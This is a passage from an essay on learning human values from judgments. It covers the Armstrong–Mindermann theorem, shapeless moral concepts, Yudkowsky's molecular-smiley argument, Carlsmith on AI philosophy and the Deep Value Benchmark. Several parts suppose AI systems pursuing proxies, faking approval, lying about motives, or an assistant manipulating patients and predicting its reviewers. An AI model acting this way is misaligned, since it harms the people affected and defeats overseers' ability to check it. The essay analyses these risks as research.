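Scorzato argues that a "grue meter" that never gives split results would either need a wider margin of error, which would make the grue theory less accurate, or depend on new physical laws and a new measurable quantity, which would make the theory longer. Scorzato then defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation, in any language, that is logically equivalent to the original and predicts the same measurements with the same precision, and "Ξ = 0" generally fails this condition on measurements.

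Scorzato's account breaks the symmetry between "green" and "grue" better than any appeal to vocabulary can. But Scorzato only aims to describe how scientists choose between theories, and doesn't promise that the simpler theory will go on succeeding. The evidence for the account is that it matches choices that scientists broadly agree on. There is much less agreement in ethics, so this kind of evidence would be harder to find there.

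At the clinic, the proposal counts against G, because the staff read the date, the agreement and the form separately. But it may also count against A. A clerk can see whether a form has a signature but has to infer free agreement from how alert the patient was, what she understood and who was pressuring her.

### When the simpler rule is wrong

A and S came out equally short only because "agreed" was one of the 16 symbols. Suppose another language has words only for things a clerk can check, so free agreement must be written as "understood and alert and unpressured and able to refuse". At four bits a symbol, A takes 32 bits and S still takes 8. The simplicity prior then favours S by 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million to one, and the clinic's record can't reduce those odds. Unless someone rules on a case like the sedated patient's, the learner will release her records with great confidence.

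More rulings don't always help, because people make mistakes. Imagine a second clinic with 1,000 rulings. In 40 of them, the patient had signed the form without really agreeing, and the reviewers, who saw only the file, released the records anyway. In the other 960, the patient had either agreed and signed or done neither, and the reviewers ruled correctly.

To keep Rule A, a learner has to treat the 40 releases as errors. If it allows for a 4% error rate, the probability of this record under A is 0.04⁴⁰ × 0.96⁹⁶⁰, or about 2⁻²⁴². The rule "release whatever the reviewers sign off", which here means going by the form, gives the record a probability of 1. This rule would score better even if its description were 240 bits longer than A's. With 10,000 rulings of the same kind, its advantage would grow to about 2,400 bits.

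So the best predictor of people's approval reproduces their systematic errors, though not their scattered ones, which no rule can predict. Reproducing these errors is a success if the target is recorded approval or the approval people would give if asked, but a failure if the target is reflective approval or goodness, even though the predictor looks very accurate.

A learner could try to model the reviewers' errors separately from their values. It might suppose that the reviewers care about agreement but mistake signatures for it. This theory predicts all 1,000 rulings, but so does the theory that the reviewers care about signatures and make no mistakes.

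### The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person with three mathematical objects:

- the *policy* π, which lists what the person does in every situation;
- the *reward function* R, which scores how much the person values each action in each situation;
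- the *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy, and so contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and blunders.

A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the learner knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Even then, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because we can combine it with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π.

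That planner sounds contrived, so we might expect a simplicity prior to reject it. In fact, such a prior favours it. Any compatible pair generates π in one easy step, by applying p to R, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. But three absurd pairs need only π and a few extra instructions, which puts them close to the minimum:

- (p_π, 0): the person values nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
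- (p_g, R_π): the reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else, and the "greedy" planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- (−p_g, −R_π): the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner always picks the lowest.

The sensible pair (p, R) also has a mirror image, (−p, −R). Here −p is the planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the mirror pair predicts exactly the same behaviour as (p, R) from opposite values, and stating it takes only two extra minus signs.

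Applied to a reviewer who released the sedated patient's records by mistake, the five pairs give very different accounts:

| Pair | What the reviewer values | How the reviewer chooses | The release was |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | patients' control over their records | sensibly, but misled by signatures | a mistake |
| (p_π, 0) | nothing | by fixed habit | neither good nor bad |
| (p_g, R_π) | whatever the reviewer does | perfectly | just what the reviewer wanted |
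| (−p_g, −R_π) | anything else | as badly as possible | as bad as every other ruling |
| (−p, −R) | patients' *lack* of control | badly, almost always failing | a lucky success |

The rule in the third row is another form of the best predictor from the second clinic. Under this rule, nothing the reviewer does is an error, so a machine that adopted it would help the reviewer keep making the same mistakes.

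The result has two limits. It assumes a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their conclusion would be false in a language built to express the sensible pair in one symbol. They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include many details about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if this conjecture is wrong and the sensible pair is the shortest of all, its mirror image would be almost as short.

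Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Some measures also penalize programs that take a long time to run, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that (p_π, 0) still counts as simple under these measures, as do the other two absurd pairs if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three, but other absurd pairs could divide the complexity between the two.

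### Assumptions that would break the tie

People can distinguish one another's aims from their mistakes, and they often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they can't have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like.

The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to turn comparisons into scores, already assumes that people usually pick the option they value more, with random slips. This rules out the possibility that people usually pick what they value less. But it also treats systematic mistakes as preferences, much as the greedy pair does. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if we know only that someone is learning to choose well over time, we can work out their favourite action in each situation, but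 nothing general about how they rank the rest. It also shows that if we assume random slips of the Bradley–Terry kind, we can limit the error in the whole reward function. That assumption doesn't fit people well, though, since it requires them to estimate the value of every option perfectly.

Researchers can instead study mistakes in cases where they already know the goal, an approach that *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses. The clinic could give its reviewers practice files with agreed answers, measure how often a signature misleads them, and correct the real rulings accordingly. Someone would have to supply the agreed answers, and the clinic would have to assume that reviewers make the same mistakes on real files.

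A different approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to stay in the hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. Both calculations lead to the same action, but they use different information. If we could inspect her calculation, we could tell which she wanted, provided we knew which part of it represented her chance of winning, but the parts of a brain are not labeled that way.

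The easiest option is to ask people what they want. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would produce the same record but call for different actions. Any method that relies on the record alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the record is. Reliable statements of what people want can distinguish the two worlds, as can experiments or well-founded limits on which worlds are possible.

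Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "reliable", because what people say is also behaviour, and the absurd pairs can explain it too. Suppose the clinic tells its reviewers about the sedation and they reply that they should have refused to release the records. On the greedy account, they wanted to release the records and now want to say that they were wrong. To count their second thoughts as a correction, the learner has to assume that people judge better once they know the facts. Observation cannot prove this assumption, but it is modest and nearly everyone already makes it.

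## Value concepts that no simple description captures

"Freely agreed" became "understood and alert and unpressured and able to refuse" in the language with words only for things a clerk can check. That definition made Rule A four times as long as Rule S, and it still isn't right. A daughter who begs her mother to let a specialist see the scans is putting pressure on her, but the mother may still agree freely. An employer who politely asks for an employee's records may leave the employee no real choice. We could change "unpressured" to "under no pressure from anyone who could punish a refusal", but the daughter could also punish a refusal, by sulking. Each repair makes the rule longer, and the repairs may never end.

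Someone who doesn't care whether patients control their own records might see a fully repaired Rule A as a list of unrelated clauses, no better than Rule G. A test that excludes gerrymandered rules could then exclude the rule people want.

### McDowell on shapeless concepts

The philosopher John McDowell raised this possibility for evaluative words in general in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). He was arguing against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who thought that values are not part of the world independent of us. Roberts explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011) that McDowell took them to hold that a value judgment has two separable parts. On this view, someone who calls an act cruel detects a feature that exists regardless of what anyone values, and also has an attitude towards that feature. A person without the attitude could therefore learn to detect the feature.

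McDowell doubted that there has to be such a feature. Nearly everyone accepts *supervenience*, the principle that if one act is cruel and another isn't, the two must also differ in some other way. McDowell pointed out that this doesn't guarantee every moral word a matching description in non-moral terms. Even if we had a long list of cruel acts, described without evaluative words, there might be no way to say in those terms why these acts and no others belong on it. To see why they belong together, we might have to understand cruelty already. A concept of this kind is *shapeless*, meaning that its instances share no pattern that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms.

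In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes examples that make the idea attractive. Margaret Little observes that it can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt or leave a person off a party's guest list, whereas the pain of a spinal tap is different. Simon Kirchin imagines a child who desperately wants chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, but it might be kind if it protects her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share the chocolate.

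An outsider might observe a thousand acts in every non-evaluative detail and hear which ones the locals call cruel, but never engage with the locals' concerns. Roberts thinks it implausible that this outsider could learn to apply the word as the locals do, and shapelessness would explain why. A machine that learns only from labelled verdicts is in much the same position.

Väyrynen distinguishes a weak version of the shapelessness thesis from a strong one. On the weak version, no non-evaluative pattern is part of what "cruel" *means*. On the strong version, cruel acts share no such pattern at all. Only the strong version would be a problem for a learner, because the weak one allows that we might still discover a pattern. Chemists made a similar discovery when they found that all water is H₂O, although nobody in 1700 meant that by "water". Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong version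 in the literature. McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against shapelessness. Kirchin concludes that evaluative concepts may be shapeless for all we know, and Väyrynen replies that they also may not be.

We can describe any rule over ten yes-or-no features with a table of 1,024 verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers on both sides of that debate agree that a huge table like this wouldn't count as a moral principle, since it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. Roughly, a rule is shapeless if it has no description much shorter than its table.

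Most possible rules are like that. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁴ statements shorter than 1,004 bits, so fewer than one rule in a million has a statement more than 20 bits shorter than its table. But nobody could learn a randomly chosen rule from examples, because after 1,000 verdicts the next one would still be equally likely to go either way. People do learn to use the word "cruel", so it can't be shapeless in quite this way.

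### The argument from learnability

Frank Jackson, who proposed the condition on projecting "grue", made a similar point with Philip Pettit and Michael Smith in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs their case in detail and then criticizes it. In outline, it runs:

1. People are competent with moral words. After enough examples, they can tell whether a new act is cruel, or at least that the case is unclear.
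2. They learned from a finite number of examples, which can't have included every case.
3. Something must therefore explain how they go on to new cases. The best explanation is that cruel acts have something in common, which people pick up from the examples.
4. Moral words apply to acts because of what those acts are like in non-moral respects.
5. So the common element is a pattern in the non-moral facts, although it may be extremely complicated.

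Jackson, Pettit and Smith use a broken promise to illustrate the role of non-moral facts in moral judgment. We hear that someone broke a promise, and we judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we decide that it was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first judgment. New descriptive information accounts for each change of mind. If cruel or wrong acts formed no descriptive pattern, it would be incredible that we apply the words "cruel" and "wrong" so consistently.

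Some philosophers doubt that there must be a common element. Wittgenstein held that games merely overlap: one game shares a feature with a second, which shares a different feature with a third. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that games still have a disjunctive feature in common, such as "F₁ or F₂ or F₃". But Rule G is disjunctive too, and, as Tsu points out, the members of any list share the property of being on the list. Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore need a pattern that a learner could use to get from old cases to new ones, not just an "or" statement that covers every case.

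Tsu also reports a dilemma from the philosopher Jay Garfield. If the pattern is short and clear, it is odd that nobody has stated it. If it is enormously complex, we need to explain how people with limited minds could learn it. The dilemma is much weaker now that ordinary image classifiers, which are also finite, can learn patterns far too complex to state. A classifier that tells cats from dogs computes its answer from the brightness of individual pixels, using millions of learned numbers, and no one could put that calculation into a useful sentence.

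Another objection draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people take longer to recognize a penguin as a bird than to recognize a robin as one. This suggests that they compare new animals with typical birds instead of checking for a feature that all birds share. People may judge cruelty in the same way. But closeness to a typical case is also a pattern, as long as there is some fixed way to measure it, so Rosch's results count more against the idea of a single common feature than against step 5. For value words, this closeness is hard to measure. By most physical measures, a painful spinal tap is closer to a kick than leaving someone out of a party is, even though leaving someone out is more likely to be cruel.

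### Learnable by whom?

Step 3 is plausible if it means only that there is some pattern people can learn, but it doesn't follow that any learner could find it. Suppose a clerk encrypts each request's reference number with a secret key and approves the request if the result is even. The rule is short and exact, and a colleague with the key can apply it to any new request. Someone without the key sees approvals and refusals in no apparent order, and if the cipher is secure, even a million past verdicts won't help them predict the next one.

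Human values are surely much easier to work out than a cipher, but people who learn the word "cruel" may also rely on experiences they already share. A child who has been left out of a game knows how that feels, so one or two examples may be enough to show her which kinds of hurt the word covers. Without that experience, she would see little in common between leaving someone out and kicking a dog.

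In his account of competence, McDowell borrows a passage from Stanley Cavell, who says that our ability to apply words to new cases in the same way depends on sharing "routes of interest and feeling" and a sense of what is similar to what. Tsu gives the example of a grown man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. In China, people would regard this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several times, note everything the performances had in common, and still not know why they were pious.

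One natural reply is that a learner can study people's responses to acts as well as the acts themselves. We could describe pious acts, for example, as the ones to which people with a certain upbringing respond in a certain way. This gives the learner a pattern to look for, even if the acts alone have none. It works well when the target is what people would approve of if asked, because that is a fact about their responses. When the target is goodness, it works only if the responses are correct, so we would have to say that an act is good if it *deserves* approval, and "deserves" is another evaluative word.

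Väyrynen doubts that any of this is peculiar to values. "Horse", "red" and "painful" are also notoriously hard to define in other terms. Biologists who study body structure face a similar difficulty, because a structure can keep its role while the molecular details underneath it change. For example, knocking out a gene may not affect how an animal develops, because other genes do the same job. Children learn to recognize horses and pain without much trouble, so if these concepts also can't be fully described in other terms, shapelessness alone can't make values unlearnable. Value concepts may differ in how much a learner has to care about, or at least understand other people caring about, before the examples look alike.

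### Dancy and particularism

Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell. He is the best-known defender of *moral particularism*, the view that morality is not best understood in terms of principles. The main argument for it is that the same fact can count in favour of an action in one situation and against it in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a remark's being funny is usually a reason to make it, and a stronger one if the mood is needlessly gloomy, but it may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive. At the clinic, the fact that the person asking for a patient's records is her husband normally supports releasing them, but it supports refusing if she has left him because he beat her.

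Particularists still have to explain how people learn right from wrong. Their critics say that we acquire moral concepts from instances, and that the instances must be similar in ways that only a believer in principles can accept. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy argues that this inference is unsound. We may instead learn from examples to be sensitive to what matters in each case. Dancy compares moral knowledge to knowledge of similarities, an analogy Smith discusses in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*. We can often see that two sisters look alike without being able to say how, and the likeness between two brothers may depend on quite different features, so someone can be good at spotting family likenesses without having a formula for them.

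But reasons can depend on context even if there are principles, because the way they depend on it might itself follow rules, such as "a husband's request supports release unless the patient has reason to fear him". The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that it must. A wise person can deal with an impressive range of new situations, and they think this is possible only if the facts that matter, and the conditions that strengthen or cancel them, are limited in number and work in regular ways. One reply, reported in the encyclopedia, is that moral wisdom is a skill with a wide range that can still fail in utterly novel circumstances. This seems believable, and if it is right, human judges are least reliable in the cases where a learner most needs their help.

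A neural network is a reasonable model of what Dancy describes. It goes from old cases to new ones using a learned measure of similarity, and nobody writes principles into it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that its weights determine an output for every input, so there is a pattern after all. Both sides could accept this description and disagree only about whether several billion numbers count as a pattern. For someone who wants to use the network, it matters more whether its measure of similarity matches ours on cases that nobody has judged, and neither side has an argument that it will.

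### Yudkowsky on poison and value-dependent categories

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), calls a value-dependent category "unnatural" if its boundary depends *sensitively* on people's complicated values.

Yudkowsky's introductory example is poison, a concept that depends partly on what we value. We can't tell by looking that hemlock is poisonous and carrots are not, but an experiment could show what each does to a human body. An imaginary substance might destroy one kidney and leave the patient to live on with the other. Another might destroy nearly all of the brain but leave enough for the body to go on breathing in a hospital bed. Most of us would call the second substance fatal and the first merely dangerous. Each destroys an organ, and we could predict what happens next without making that distinction. We make it because we care much more about brains than about kidneys.

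Real cases can fall close to such a line. In 2005, after years of litigation, doctors removed the feeding tube of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman in Florida. A scan could show how much of her brain was left, but it couldn't settle whether removing the tube was murder unless people first agreed on which facts about her mattered.

A category can depend on values without being gerrymandered. The essay *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* illustrates the difference between useful and gerrymandered categories with an example. Suppose you have to guess a number picked at random from 1 to 8. If you always guess the average, 4.5, your mean squared error will be 5.25. Learning whether the number is even or odd reduces the error only to 5, while learning whether it is at most 4 reduces it to 1.25. So "1 to 4" is a more useful category for guessing the number than "odd",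 whose members are spread across the range.

That ranking depends on how we measure error, and so on what we want to know. Suppose the number is how many guests will come to a dance, and you care only about whether somebody will be left without a partner. Count a leftover guest as 1 and no leftover guest as 0:

| What you learn | Average squared error about the number | Average squared error about a leftover guest |
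|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| Even or odd | 5 | 0 |
| 1–4 or 5–8 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

"Odd" now fits perfectly, and "1 to 4" is useless. An observer who cared only about size would find the host's way of sorting numbers bizarre, but given the host's concern, the facts determine which grouping is best. Similarly, "freely agreed" may look gerrymandered to someone interested in paperwork but natural to someone who cares about patients' control over their lives.

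### The exchange with Hibbard

Yudkowsky applied the idea to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then hard-wiring what they had learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a system might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

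Hibbard replied indignantly that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build recognizers of human expressions that are more accurate than people. Hibbard argued that these would certainly not misclassify microscopic pictures as human expressions, and that Yudkowsky had no right to assume an implementation too poor to make "discriminations that are trivial to current humans".

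In Yudkowsky's view, this answer conflates two abilities. A computer can easily detect that a molecular smiley differs from a human smile by comparing the two images. Deciding whether the smiley counts as a positive example is much harder, because the image itself doesn't contain that information. If people have labelled some smiles as positive, and some frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative, then a rule that accepts molecular smileys fits the labels, and so does one that rejects them.

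Hibbard's appeal to accuracy doesn't settle this. We can check that a recognizer beats people at reading human faces, but its score is weak evidence of how it would classify objects that weren't in the test. His reply does contain the good idea that a very capable system could learn a lot about people, including that they wouldn't accept molecular smileys as happiness. It would then have the right information, even if the values its designers had hard-wired earlier didn't use it.

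Yudkowsky thinks the molecular smiley seems obviously wrong to us because we judge it by our own wishes without noticing, then mistake that judgment for a plain fact about smiles. In another setting, we would readily say that the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, although she is only paint.

Yudkowsky points out that a powerful machine could have a perfect concept of a human smile and still wire people's faces into permanent grins. It would be applying the word "smile" correctly, but smiling is only a proxy for happiness. In 2004 Hibbard amended the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would help to define happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine might then manufacture things that resemble people saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

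### Considerations that leave no trace

The essay's most general claim is that no amount of induction from past judgments can recover our answers to questions that never came up when we made those judgments. Suppose we train a machine on labeled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Nobody in those pictures is on life support with most of their brain gone, so we never have to ask whether a breathing body without a working mind is still a person. That question has no influence on our labels, so it "casts no shadow" on the data.

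This seems right for a set of labelled pictures, and also for the clinic's 1,000 rulings, because the reviewers never had to consider how sedation affects an agreement. But people leave other evidence of what they care about. Ancient Greek writers argued about the soul, a good death, and whether life is worth living without reason, and some of what they wrote bears on Terri Schiavo's case. A consideration missing from one set of verdicts can be common elsewhere, just as agreement and paperwork always matched in the clinic's files but not in the hospital's other areas.

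This is why large language models seem to many people to answer Yudkowsky's argument. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes arguments about consent, life support and artificial happiness. A current chatbot asked whether filling the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces would make anyone happy will answer no and explain why, and it doesn't need labelled examples of molecular smileys to do so.

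The usual reply, as with natural abstractions, is that a model can have a concept without being guided by it. Con artists can understand trust well and use that understanding to rob people. A model's answer to a question about smiley faces is evidence of what it knows, but its behaviour when it has something to gain is better evidence of what guides it.

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky described the real problem as communicating to a machine the boundaries of categories like "good", which no training data can fully specify. Language models have made much of that communication easier than the essay suggested. But the essay was about the boundaries a machine *acts on*, and a good answer in conversation doesn't show that the machine has learned those.

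A learner with words only for checkable things needs a long definition of the clinic's Rule A, and that definition will still have gaps. One that has learned the concept of consent from human writing can state the rule in a word, so a few verdicts might be enough to select it. But it has also learned the concepts "signed form" and "whatever the reviewers will accept", and reading about consent doesn't rule those out.

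### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

People who extend a concept to a strange case often end up doing philosophy, looking for a reflective equilibrium between their principles and their reactions to particular cases. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will have to do a lot of this, because they will face situations unlike any that people have judged. He suspects that there is often no single correct way to do it.

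Take the question of whether it is permissible to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will disagree, of course. But even people who start with the same values could refine them in different ways and reach different verdicts. We may still want an AI system to refine them in *our* way, although that way is complicated, depends on accidents of human psychology, and is something we don't understand well ourselves. If so, teaching a machine ethics may be less like teaching it mathematics and more like bringing someone up in a culture. (There is also the question of whose culture, since people may differ in how they reflect as well as in what they value.)

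Carlsmith distinguishes being able to do such philosophy from being disposed to do it. Sufficiently advanced systems will probably have the ability, because they will know how people would extend a concept. The larger challenge is getting them to extend it that way when they act. This is harder in ethics because there is so little feedback. Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but a moral consensus that forms over time could still be mistaken.

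Carlsmith argues that machines can learn our concepts imperfectly without dooming us. Many of the worst things an AI system could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are easy to classify as bad without subtle philosophy. People also often get philosophical questions wrong, usually without disaster. A machine whose notion of honesty differs slightly from ours ("schmonesty") could still behave honestly in every case that matters.

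Strange cases also often matter less. If you value life and come across a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation, you may not be able to say whether it is alive. But the features that make you hesitate also make it less like the living things you care about, so a wrong answer matters less. This reasoning is sensible for cases at the edge of a concept, but a case unlike any in the record can still be clear and matter just as much. The sedated patient is unlike anyone in the clinic's files, yet she is a clear example of someone who hasn't freely agreed, and the release would harm her as much as anyone.

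Carlsmith's other main limit concerns how strongly a system optimizes for its concepts. Yudkowsky had argued that we couldn't even build a machine that makes only real paperclips, because it would search out objects that fit its concept of a paperclip but not ours. Carlsmith answers that a concept has to hold up only under the optimization that a system actually applies to it. A system that tries to stay honest while doing something else applies less optimization to its concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

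Suppose a learner's concept of a good action is wrong about one option in 1,000 and scores those options highest. If the learner picks an option at random, it goes wrong 0.1% of the time. If it uses the same concept to pick the highest-scoring of ten random options, it goes wrong about 1% of the time, and with 1,000 options, about 63%.

Carlsmith acknowledges that avoiding maximization is only a partial remedy. A system that pursues some result under a rule against lying may look for the statement that comes closest to a lie without breaking the rule. It then ends up at the edge of the concept of honesty even though it never tried to maximize it.

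Carlsmith considers manipulation the clearest case in which getting a concept slightly wrong could do permanent damage. Brainwashing is obviously manipulative, but emotional rhetoric may or may not be, and we understand the difference poorly. Parents, teachers and advertisers all influence people, but none can predict a listener's reactions as well as a highly capable AI system might.

The same difficulty could easily arise at the clinic. Suppose its assistant starts phoning patients to ask for their agreement, and can predict how each will react to any wording. It could get almost anyone to say yes while they were fully alert, well informed and under no threat. The 1,000 rulings do not show which of these patients freely agreed. The clinic could ask its reviewers, but the assistant might also be able to predict their answer to each wording of the question.

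## Experiments on how people and language models extend judgments

Philosophers have argued about which rule a learner ought to extend to new cases, and experiments can show which one it actually extends. Researchers usually give the learner examples that fit several rules, then ask about a case where those rules give different answers. The sedated patient is such a case, because the clinic's 1,000 rulings fit rules that differ on what to do.

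### The size principle

Suppose a friend has a four-sided die and a ten-sided die, secretly rolls one of them four times, and reads out 3, 1, 4 and 2. Either die could have produced these numbers, but each number has a chance of 1/4 on the four-sided die and 1/10 on the ten-sided one, so this sequence is about 39 times (2.5⁴) as probable with the four-sided die. After eight rolls with nothing above 4, the factor is about 1,500.

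Psychologists call this the *size principle*. Suppose n examples come at random from the cases a rule covers, and they fit both a narrow rule N and a broader rule B that includes it. If N covers |N| cases and B covers |B|:

P(examples | N) / P(examples | B) = (|B| / |N|)ⁿ

The principle may help explain how children learn that "dog" doesn't mean animals in general, even if nobody tells them that cats aren't dogs. If the word covered every animal, it would be quite a coincidence if the first five examples were all dogs.

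The moral rule "don't steal" forbids taking other people's things, but most people don't think they break it by failing to stop a thief. Some psychologists attribute such distinctions to emotional reactions, and others to an innate moral grammar, like the innate grammar Noam Chomsky proposed for language. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, argues that a learner could infer them from examples by the size principle. Suppose that "don't steal" also forbade letting others steal, and that half of all violations were of that kind. The chance that ten random violations were all acts of stealing would then be 1 in 1,024, so seeing ten such examples would be evidence for the narrower rule.

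*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post, describes a study in which people saw examples of violations of a rule and were asked which other cases would violate it. When every example had the form "someone did something that caused an outcome", people extended the rule to other actions and outcomes of that form, but not to someone who had failed to prevent an outcome.

The size principle predicts this, but adults already know many rules like "don't steal", so they may expect any new rule to be about actions. Nichols and Alisabeth Ayars examined that expectation in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*. In two of their studies, people first learned three rules that forbade allowing an outcome as well as causing it, and they then expected a new rule to do the same. In another study, people who had read about laws that punish even accidents were more likely to think that a rule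 they learned afterward covered accidents too.

People therefore seem to form overhypotheses about rules, as they do about bags of marbles. Ayars and Nichols suggest that the original expectation also came from experience, since most of the rules people encounter are about actions. That is plausible, but people could also abandon an inborn expectation after three counterexamples, so the studies don't show where the expectation came from. The studies also used fairly simple rules. Ordinary moral judgment depends on self-defence, honest mistakes, threats, provocation and unreasonable risks, and nobody has shown that people could learn all of this in the same way.

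People can also learn from the absence of a rule. In *Rational rules*, Nichols offers a statistical account of how people come to believe in a principle of liberty, that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed. If parents and teachers mention only prohibitions, a child can reasonably infer that everything else is allowed. A visitor to a military base who sees only signs saying what is permitted might infer that everything else is forbidden. Even if these two learners agreed about every case that someone had judged, they would treat unjudged cases very differently.

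### When the size principle applies

The size principle is compatible with the earlier result that rules keep their starting odds if they fit the record equally well, because the two apply to examples that come about differently. When a request arrives at the clinic, the staff's ruling is evidence only about the verdict. Rules A, S and G all predict that verdict with certainty, so the ruling leaves their odds unchanged. If a teacher instead picks an example *because* the rule covers it, the choice is also evidence of how broadly the rule applies.

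Suppose someone teaches the clinic's assistant by showing it ten releases, picked at random from those the correct rule permits, and all ten have both the patient's agreement and a signed form. Suppose also that the four possible kinds of request (both, agreement only, form only, neither) are equally common. The four simple rules that fit then do very differently:

| Rule | Kinds of request it permits | Chance that ten random examples all have both |
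|---|---|---|
| Require both | 1 of 4 | 1 |
| Go by agreement | 2 of 4 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Go by the form | 2 of 4 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Accept either | 3 of 4 | 1 in 59,049 |

Unless it started with a strong preference for another rule, the assistant would now require both agreement and a signed form, so it would refuse to release the sedated patient's records. It would also refuse a patient who had freely agreed over the telephone but signed nothing, so it wouldn't have learned that agreement matters more than paperwork. The agreement rule and the form rule would still be tied because they permit equally many kinds of request.

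On its own, the principle favours gerrymandered rules, because the narrowest rule that fits the ten releases is a list of those ten. Something else, such as a preference for short rules, has to count against lists.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. Because the coin had always been there in training, the rewards couldn't distinguish getting the coin from reaching the right-hand end.

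Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, gave language models a similar test about people's values. Each model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which a value and a superficial feature always went together. For instance, the user might always choose an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally, rather than one that is fair and writes informally. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose a fair, formal tool or a harm-avoiding, informal one.

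The researchers took the values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties, which includes keeping promises and avoiding harm, and from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values, of which they used social ones such as tradition and security. They used a language model to generate candidates for the superficial features and kept 20 that human raters considered shallow, fairly neutral and widely applicable. They set the choices in eight fields, including healthcare, finance and law.

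Nine models each received 12,000 questions. In their usable answers, they followed the value 30% of the time and the superficial feature 70% of the time. Every model followed the value significantly less often than the 50% expected by chance. The rate was 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism, but much lower for keeping promises and self-improvement.

In follow-up tests, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, or told them explicitly to go by the deeper value:

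| Model | Standard question | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| All nine models | 30% | 25% | 33% |

Reasoning made things worse, possibly because the models' written reasoning often mentioned the superficial features and gave them more prominence.

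More examples did not help either. The models followed the value in 31% of cases when given the fewest examples, and in 30% when given 20 or 40. This isn't a failing because, as with the clinic's rulings, more examples of the same kind can't show which feature matters.

It is also unclear how often a good learner *should* follow the value here. Ashkinaze and colleagues borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that our deeper values are things we want to want. But they asked the models what the user would *choose*, and people don't always choose what they would endorse on reflection. Some of the superficial features are also decent reasons for a choice. In one published example, the user picks between a contract-review tool that adapts to its users and one that always works the same way. Someone shopping for such a tool might well care more about that difference than about the moral duty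 mentioned later in the sentence.

However, this can't be the whole explanation, because the models followed the value only 33% of the time even when explicitly told to. They seem to have had trouble working out which value lay behind the choices. When the researchers named the values, the models matched them to the options with high accuracy.

People were good at that matching too. In one check, they were given the value a user preferred and predicted the matching choice in 91% of 200 trials. In another, they were given the combination of value and feature each option was meant to have, and told the options apart in 98% of 210 trials. The models, however, had to infer the value. Nobody in the study did the models' task, so we can't tell whether people would also score 30% or do better. People shown forty formal, harm-avoiding tools might well notice the formality first.

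The nine models are also old. The newest dates from April 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since. The researchers compared five pairs of larger and smaller versions, and in three of them the smaller version followed the value more often, so size alone probably wouldn't raise the rate. But developers also train later models differently, so the 30% figure may not apply to them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

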